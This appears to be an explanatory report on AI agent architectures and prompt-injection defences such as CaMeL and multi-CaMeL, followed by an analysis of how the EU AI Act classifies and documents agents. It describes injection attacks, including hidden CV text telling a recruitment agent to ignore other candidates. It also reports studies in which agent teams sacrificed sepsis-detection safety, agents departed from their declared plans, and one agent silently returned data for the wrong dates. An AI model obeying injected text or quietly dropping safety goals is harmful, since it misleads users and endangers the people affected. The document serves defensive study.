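In the fixed-program version, the privileged model writes something like this before anyone opens the library:

1. Ask the user for permission, then install the new version.
2. Run the tests.
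3. For each failing test, up to 30, give the error and the relevant file to the quarantined model, and save the repaired file.
4. Run the tests again.
5. Show the user the result, ask for permission and submit the change.

If this program never calls the web search tool, nothing in the library can make the agent call it, even if the developers stop requiring the user's approval. Counting the versions with and without that approval, there are four to compare.

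| Version | User-role level | Can text from the library add a tool call? |
|---|---|---|
| Single loop, approval | 4 | Yes, but installing and submitting need approval |
| Fixed program, approval | 4 | No |
| Single loop, observer | 5 | Yes |
| Fixed program, observer | 5 | No |

An agent's architecture and its autonomy vary independently. The fixed-program observer version acts with less human involvement than the single-loop approval version, yet it has the stronger guarantee about its tool calls. Anyone who took the fixed program as a sign of low autonomy would therefore get the user's role wrong. Shahriar and colleagues' survey of agent security also records architecture and autonomy as separate properties.

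User approval and the guarantee cannot replace each other. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. The guarantee does not cover the quality of a repair, so the program will submit a poor one unless the user rejects it.

The guarantee covers calls to tools but not what happens inside them, which is an important limit for coding agents. When the program runs the tests, it also runs the library's code and the quarantined model's repairs, which can do anything the test environment permits. The developers would need to run the tests in a container with no internet access and nothing valuable inside.

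The fixed program is also less flexible. If a repair required a newer version of a second library, the single loop could request to install it, but the program would have no step for that. Coding agents often learn what they need to do from what they read. This may be why Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in their ten case studies, match the software engineering agent with a separation between privileged and quarantined models but not with plan-then-execute.

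#### Checking the program before it runs

An auditor can examine a fixed program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL that converts the privileged model's program into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. A model checker, software that examines every path through these states, then tests the program against rules before the agent makes any tool call.

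A rule for the library-upgrade agent could be written as

AG(submit → asked)

where AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the program submits a change, it has already asked the user. If there is a path that breaks the rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the privileged model can try to correct the program. CaMeLoT represents loops approximately, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. The rule also establishes only that the program asks. Another rule, or the approval tool itself, would have to ensure that the program stops when the user refuses.

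Nobody can check a single loop this way, because its later tool calls do not exist until the model chooses them.

A small redesign can remove the guarantee. If the developers let the privileged model read the test output and rewrite the program, the agent would probably complete more upgrades, but text from the library could then affect the plan. The agent would still have a planner and an executor, and the user would still approve the same two actions, so a record containing only "planner–executor, Level 4" would not show the change.

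### When one agent instructs another

A multi-agent system can lose CaMeL's security guarantee even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a lead agent calls other agents as if they were tools. Each agent trusts the instruction it receives because it treats its caller as its user. But that instruction can include text the lead agent got from a tool, and the called agent will then trust that text even though it was untrusted when the lead agent received it.

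They prove that this is a general problem in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool. The proof assumes that agents can return a tool's result and use it in later calls. Take an agent with access to the untrusted tool:

1. If it has an agent below it, some request will lead it to call the tool and put the result in an instruction to that agent.
2. If it has an agent above it, some request will lead that agent to call it, receive the tool's result, and call it again with an instruction based on the result.

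In either case, an agent's plan depends on untrusted text, so the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity even though each part has it.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two channels. One carries an instruction in ordinary language, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model handles only by variable name. In the orchestrator version of the library-upgrade agent, the lead could tell a repair agent to fix the file in one variable so that the test in another passes, but it could not copy the error message into the instruction.

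To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, among several agents. For each model and configuration, the table shows the share of 949 tests in which an injected instruction succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
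| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the successes in the middle column involved untrusted text that had become part of an instruction to another agent. They were so rare that a test with a few dozen attempts could easily have found none, but the proof shows that the gap exists.

GPT-5.5 scored zero without any of these defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that it is immune, since a large public competition found weaknesses in every frontier model it covered. If its assumptions hold, the guarantee also covers instructions that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a test score covers only those that somebody tried.

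### What the guarantee costs

A case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues later measured a larger drop in performance when they ran five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. All five models completed more tasks without CaMeL. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for those two.

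Most of the failures came from finalizing the program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can respond to a surprising result by calling another tool, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes the call. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions. In some runs, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for different ones, and the program that called it continued without detecting the error.

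The defence also takes time. *ToolFence* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. CaMeL has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and call the quarantined model for each piece of untrusted text.

These drawbacks appear to shrink as models improve, and the design is spreading to other kinds of agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole program, including branches and loops, before any model processes a screenshot. For now, though, agents complete noticeably fewer tasks with this design, so a buyer has good reason to find out whether an agent uses it.

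### Plans that nothing enforces

Critics of architectural records can object that a visible plan does not prove the agent followed it. Many agents write a plan into the model's context and then run an ordinary loop that does not force the model to follow the plan.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow their own plans. Three open models wrote plans and then worked through them in a reason-and-act loop. A plan counted as followed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, no matter how many other actions it took in between. On simulated household tasks, web navigation and software repair, agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On another web benchmark, WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%.

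On the household tasks, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

These percentages are approximate because a program matched steps to actions. On 100 sampled runs, it agreed only modestly with two human raters (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), though the raters agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). People evidently find it hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan, which is a problem for any auditor who compares a plan file with a log.

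Oota and colleagues also built executors whose code steps through the plan, so the steps always run in order. But on the household tasks, agents with hierarchical plans, which break a goal into subgoals, completed the full plan before their budget ran out in only 30% to 41% of cases. An enforced plan is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent will keep its steps in order than that it will finish them.

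A score for partial compliance can be misleading in another way. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent whose prompt contains a standard plan of finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, patching it and validating the patch. Their score combines three fractions:

PC = (*C* × *O* × *F*)^(1/3)

*C* is the share of planned phases that occur at all. *O* is the share that first occur in the planned order. *F* is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of distinct phases, planned and unplanned. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits without testing has *C* = 2/4, *O* = 2/4 and *F* = 1, so its score is about 0.63.

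Liu and colleagues found that compliance varied between models and was generally higher when the agent resolved the issue. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. But if the score were applied to the library-upgrade agent, skipping the user's approval would lower it by the same amount as skipping a final summary. An auditor who cares about approval should check that step separately, and preferably also confirm that the orchestration code enforces it.

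### Errors in single agents and teams

Architecture might also help predict mistakes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns work and reviews it.
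- A decentralised team has agents that debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk to one another.

They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the computing budget. The table shows average success for a single agent and a centralised team, and the relative change in success from using each of two kinds of team.

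| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Change, centralised | Change, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

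A team of agents helps with financial analysis because the agents can research a company's regulatory filings, news and operations in parallel. Crafting an item in Minecraft requires a short sequence of moves, but the centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory. A single agent could do both almost instantly, while the team used up its budget on messages. The small differences in software repair deserve little weight, because each combination covered only 20 tasks.

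The most dramatic figures in the study need care. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. They do not mean that a team fails 17 times as many tasks. The ratio of failure rates is

*A* = (1 − *P*<sub>team</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>single</sub>)

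where *P* is the share of tasks completed. Across all the benchmarks, independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so *A* = 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.2. In the researchers' statistical model, the larger measure also had no significant effect on success after they accounted for other features of coordination.

That model gives some support for recording an agent's architecture. It picked the best of the five architectures for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 54% for a method that used only the language model's capability. Predicting the success rate was harder. A simple version using the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, and adding detailed measures of how the agents coordinated raised this only to 37.3%. A list of an agent's components is therefore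 more useful for choosing between designs on a known task than for forecasting how often one design will fail.

#### Safety in teams

A team of agents can also make different choices from a single agent that uses the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave software tasks either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coding agents. They used five Claude models and ran most combinations about 30 times.

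One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients required treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient.

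Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a task that involved keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Results for one model and task therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

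The sepsis gap came largely from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own parts of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and fix the problem. In a statistical analysis across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

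These experiments are good evidence that architecture can affect safety when human involvement stays the same. No person supervised either arrangement, so a user-role scale would put the single agent and the team at the same level. An official who raised the team's autonomy level because of its worse results would be mislabeling higher risk as greater autonomy.

They also show that a diagram of the components may reveal little about that risk. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one of the existing coding agents responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification first. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's range with every model. The team still had the same nine agents and the same connections, and the main changes were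 to the agents' instructions and authority. All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a conflict between goals, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work such as a library upgrade.

### Simple loops and elaborate orchestration

With strong models, it is hard to find evidence that elaborate orchestration makes agents much more capable, which weakens the case for auditors to treat it as a warning sign. The nonprofit METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial coding agents with METR's own research designs.

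METR compared Claude Code, which can start sub-agents, with a simple reason-and-act loop, running both on Anthropic's Opus 4.5. It also compared Codex, which is mostly a simple loop, with Triframe, running both on OpenAI's GPT-5. Triframe is a more elaborate design in which several sub-agents propose and rate possible actions before each step. Neither difference in performance was statistically significant. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

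Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage, since people usually work alongside them and METR's tests involved no user. Successors to both models have also come out since the tests in February 2026. Still, the result agrees with the small losses that Kim, Gu and colleagues found for teams in software repair.

Structure made more difference for the open models that Oota and colleagues tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 38% in a simple loop and 44% with an orchestrator and workers. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B went from 18% to 33%. The largest gain was on household tasks, where DeepSeek's success rate rose from 44% in a simple loop to 92% with an executor that tries several plans and keeps the best result. Part of that gain comes from having several attempts, since the orchestrator design reached 96% when it could retry a failed task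 three times.

The same orchestration can nearly double one model's success rate and make no measurable difference to another's. An auditor therefore cannot judge how capable an agent is just from knowing that it has an orchestrator, and would need results for the particular model and task.

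## How the EU AI Act separated classification from technical documentation

Auditors may need to know how developers built an agent, but the agent's category does not have to provide this information. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on the use intended by its provider, the company that supplies it. The provider of a high-risk system must then describe its architecture in separate technical documentation.

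### From a list of techniques to a general definition

The first draft of the Act depended more on technique. In April 2021, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defined an AI system as software that developers had built with at least one technique from a list, Annex I, and that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The list had three groups:

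- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The Commission wanted the definition to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". It added the list for legal certainty and proposed giving itself the power to update the list as techniques changed.

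The third group made the definition very broad. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to past sales uses a statistical approach and produces a prediction, so it would have been an AI system under a literal reading. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, a table of comments from national governments, one delegation objected that the definition was also too narrow, because its focus on software might exclude AI that is purely hardware.

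The table shows how the definition changed.

| Text | Techniques in the definition | Autonomy in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Any on the Annex I list | Not mentioned |
| Council presidency, November 2021 | Any on the list, used for learning, reasoning or modelling | Not mentioned |
| Council, December 2022 | Machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | "Elements of autonomy" |
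| Parliament, June 2023 | None | "Varying levels of autonomy" |
| Final Act, 2024 | None | "Varying levels of autonomy" |

The Council of the EU's November 2021 compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added a requirement that a system infer how to achieve its objectives. The presidency wanted to provide more legal clarity and exclude traditional software. A year later, the Council deleted the annex for similar reasons and named two families of techniques in the definition itself. Parliament then removed the techniques and used wording close to the OECD's definition of AI.

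The final definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the Act's introductory text, the legislators wanted legal certainty, agreement with international organisations and enough flexibility for rapid technical change. *Recital 12* still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible, so a shorter form of the list remains outside the definition.

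The Act uses the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" but contains no scale of autonomy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats autonomy as a minimum condition, which any system with "some reasonable degree of independence of actions" meets. A system can meet it even if a person enters every input by hand, as long as the system generates the output itself. All six versions of the library-upgrade agent therefore qualify, and the definition does not distinguish between a user who approves the submission and one who only watches.

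### Techniques in the 2025 guidelines

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the autonomy part of the definition concerns a system's ability to interact with its environment, not its technique or model architecture.

The explanation of "infers" is a different matter. The Commission treats the two families from Recital 12 as "AI techniques" and then places several kinds of system outside the definition, although it accepts that some of them can infer in a narrow way:

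- systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, such as linear regression
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead using a hand-written scoring rule
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's

Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission lists search among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques, yet excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It also suggests that long-established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Two programs that do the same job could then differ in legal status because one uses an older method.

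The guidelines therefore reintroduced distinctions between techniques, and they conclude that whether a system counts as an AI system should depend on its "specific architecture and functionality". They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The difficulty is mostly theoretical for agents, because an agent that uses a language model relies on machine learning and is therefore an AI system, whether its developers built a single loop or an orchestrator.

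### The debate over technology-neutral law

Lawyers were debating technology-neutral drafting long before the AI Act. In "Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?" (2006), Bert-Jaap Koops distinguishes several reasons for wanting neutrality. Lawmakers may want to apply the same standards online and offline, to avoid favouring one technology over its competitors, or to make a statute last, since a rule that names no technology should need fewer revisions. Koops supports abstracting from particular technologies where this makes a law more durable, as long as people can still tell what the law requires of them.

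In "Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality" (2007), Chris Reed distinguishes between kinds of neutrality. A technology-indifferent rule applies to an activity whatever technology people use. An implementation-neutral rule applies only to a certain technology but does not favour one way of building it. Reed also describes rules that at first suit only one implementation, though other implementations could be adapted to comply.

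The AI Act is not technology-indifferent in Reed's sense. Suppose an employer's program rejects every applicant without a university degree. If a programmer wrote that rule by hand, Recital 12 probably excludes the program from the Act. If a model learned the same rule from past hiring decisions, the Act applies. Both programs treat applicants the same way, and other laws, such as those on discrimination, cover both. The Act is closer to implementation-neutral among systems that count as AI.

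Paul Ohm makes the opposite case in "The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws" (2010). A surveillance law that names a technology becomes outdated when people move to a new one, so legislators have to reconsider the balance between police powers and privacy. A neutral law can extend to the new technology without that debate. For example, US rules on pen registers, devices that record dialled telephone numbers, originally applied to telephones. In 2001 Congress reworded them to cover routing and addressing information in general, which extended them to internet communications that reveal much more than a list of calls.

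Brad Greenberg's "Rethinking Technology Neutrality" (2016) argues from copyright law that legislators cannot foresee the technologies to which a neutral rule will apply, so courts have to work out its scope later, and developers cannot be sure in advance what is legal. For example, Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet and gave each subscriber a separate antenna and copy, hoping that each transmission would count as private. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled against it, largely because the service closely resembled cable television. The dissenting judges objected that resemblance was too vague a test.

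The AI Act gives some support to both sides. The word "infers" is so vague that the Commission needed a dozen pages to explain the definition, and even then had to rely on techniques. But the 2021 list was no more certain in practice, because its third group included so much ordinary software. Classifying by architecture also has the problem seen in Aereo, where a rule based on the number of antennas would have let the company choose its legal status by choosing its architecture.

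Unforeseen general-purpose models caused a more serious problem, because the original draft classified systems by use and these models have no single use. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* explains that the initial draft did not include such models and that legislators added them as generative AI spread. Classification by purpose had continued to work when developers changed how they built a hiring tool or a credit-scoring system, but models that could be part of either required a new chapter.

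### Purpose determines high-risk status

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs third-party assessment. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education and access to essential services.

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which resembles design intent in J3016, except that the provider has less freedom to declare it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the evidence of intended purpose includes instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider cannot avoid high-risk status by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertisements show recruiters using the product. Tesla's advertising conflicted with its declared Level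 2, and under this approach a regulator would have to consider both.

An outsider can check much of this evidence without the code. Under the draft, if a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the agent's intended purpose includes those tasks. The library-upgrade agent has one narrow purpose that is not in Annex III, so none of its six versions is high-risk on that ground, though a general office agent with the same architecture could be.

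The law firm McCann FitzGerald reports in *Employment Spotlight* that adding a "human in the loop" does not by itself change a system's classification. It can help to show that the system qualifies for an exception, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. But the European Union (2024) allows no such exception for an Annex III system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work.

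Under the EU AI Act, a hiring agent that needs human approval to reject applicants and one that can reject them without it are both high-risk, so high-risk status does not indicate a level of autonomy. Autonomy does affect the provider's duties, because human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

### One recruitment agent built in two ways

Suppose a provider sells an agent that reads job applications, scores the applicants and invites the best ten to an interview. In the single-loop design, one model reads the applications and chooses each action as it goes. In the planner–executor design, a planner writes the steps and scoring criteria before any model reads an application, and the orchestration code prevents later changes to the steps.

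| | Single loop | Planner–executor |
|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk? | Yes, for evaluating candidates | Yes, for evaluating candidates |
| Architecture to document | One model that reads, scores and acts | A planner, an executor and the code that enforces the plan |
| What hidden text in an application could influence | Scores and later tool calls | Scores, but not the sequence of tool calls |

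The last row is an example of the prompt injection risk, where an applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the agent to ignore the other candidates. The technical documentation, unlike the classification, should reflect which design handles this better.

Annex IV of the Act lists what that documentation must contain. The provider must describe the system architecture and explain how the software components build on or feed into each other. The provider must also describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data requirements, the human oversight measures, the tests and the cybersecurity measures. For the planner–executor version, a good description would identify which component reads the applications and what stops that component from changing the plan.

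Splitting the agent into smaller parts would not help the provider avoid these duties. An orchestrator might have one sub-agent extract qualifications, another compare them with the advertisement, and a third sort the results, and each job could look like a narrow procedural task. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing such a system as a whole, including when it is agentic. ARC, by contrast, starts with a separate rating for each agent.

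The documentation is less accessible than the evidence of purpose. Providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Authorities can demand the documentation, and can obtain the source code if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient. Applicants and independent researchers have no general right to either. Officials can therefore examine an agent's architecture, but the Act does not guarantee that they will do so before the agent starts screening applicants.

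An employer that starts using a general-purpose agent for recruitment, a use the agent's provider had excluded, changes the system's purpose. The employer can then become the provider of a high-risk system and have to document an architecture it did not design. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the original provider to supply technical documentation and access in such cases, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Without these, the employer may be unable to describe the architecture adequately and would have to choose another product.

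If the provider replaced the single loop with a planner and an executor, the agent would remain high-risk, but the provider would have to update the documentation. A change that affects compliance and was not foreseen in the original assessment also requires a new assessment, much as it would under the proposed autonomy certificates.

### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the recruitment agent. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

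The main reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU time. This is largely right about classification, since Annexes III and IV are unchanged.

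The delay makes architecture relevant because a recruitment agent already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Two identical agents could therefore come to have different duties if one provider rebuilt its software. The European Union does not specify whether replacing a single loop with a planner and an executor would count as a significant change, but a change of that size probably would.

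The amendments also introduced a classification by technology. An outside organisation must assess some high-risk systems, and a new Annex XIV contains codes for the kinds of AI each organisation is competent to assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies that have no other code, "including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both codes, which could cause confusion about who may assess it but would not affect whether it is high-risk.

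A new prohibition that applies from 2 December 2026 also mentions architecture. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to providers if this is the system's purpose, or if the system's design, training, architecture or other features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Under this ban, architecture is evidence of what a system will do, and no particular design is illegal.

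### The training-computation threshold

The Act does use a technical measure for general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including those with high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

For a typical language model, a common estimate of training computation is

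*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, it would need 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

Legislators chose this measure to approximate a model's capabilities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and training computation was one of the relevant ways to estimate these when the Act took effect. Capabilities are difficult to test completely, and developers can't test them before the model exists, but they can estimate the computation before training begins. This makes an early deadline possible. According to Hannes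 Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will.

The threshold is easier to audit than "high impact", at least for someone with access to the developer's records, but it is less robust. Better training methods can produce a highly capable model with fewer operations, and cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. The measure also does not reflect improvements to the surrounding software, such as the filtering of tool results that made Opus 4.6 more accurate without additional training.

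The Act allows for such errors by treating the threshold as a presumption of systemic risk, not a definition. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it, using criteria such as benchmark results, input and output types, and the number of users. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises systemic risk as a flexible but uncertain legal category. The threshold reduces that uncertainty for most providers, but not for those whose models are close to it or unusually capable for their size.

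The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that does not require the full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms or hardware improve. Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way.

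The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late November 2026, unchanged by the Digital Omnibus. It has become more important in practice because the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control, but the high-risk rules for a recruitment agent built on one of those models do not apply for another year.
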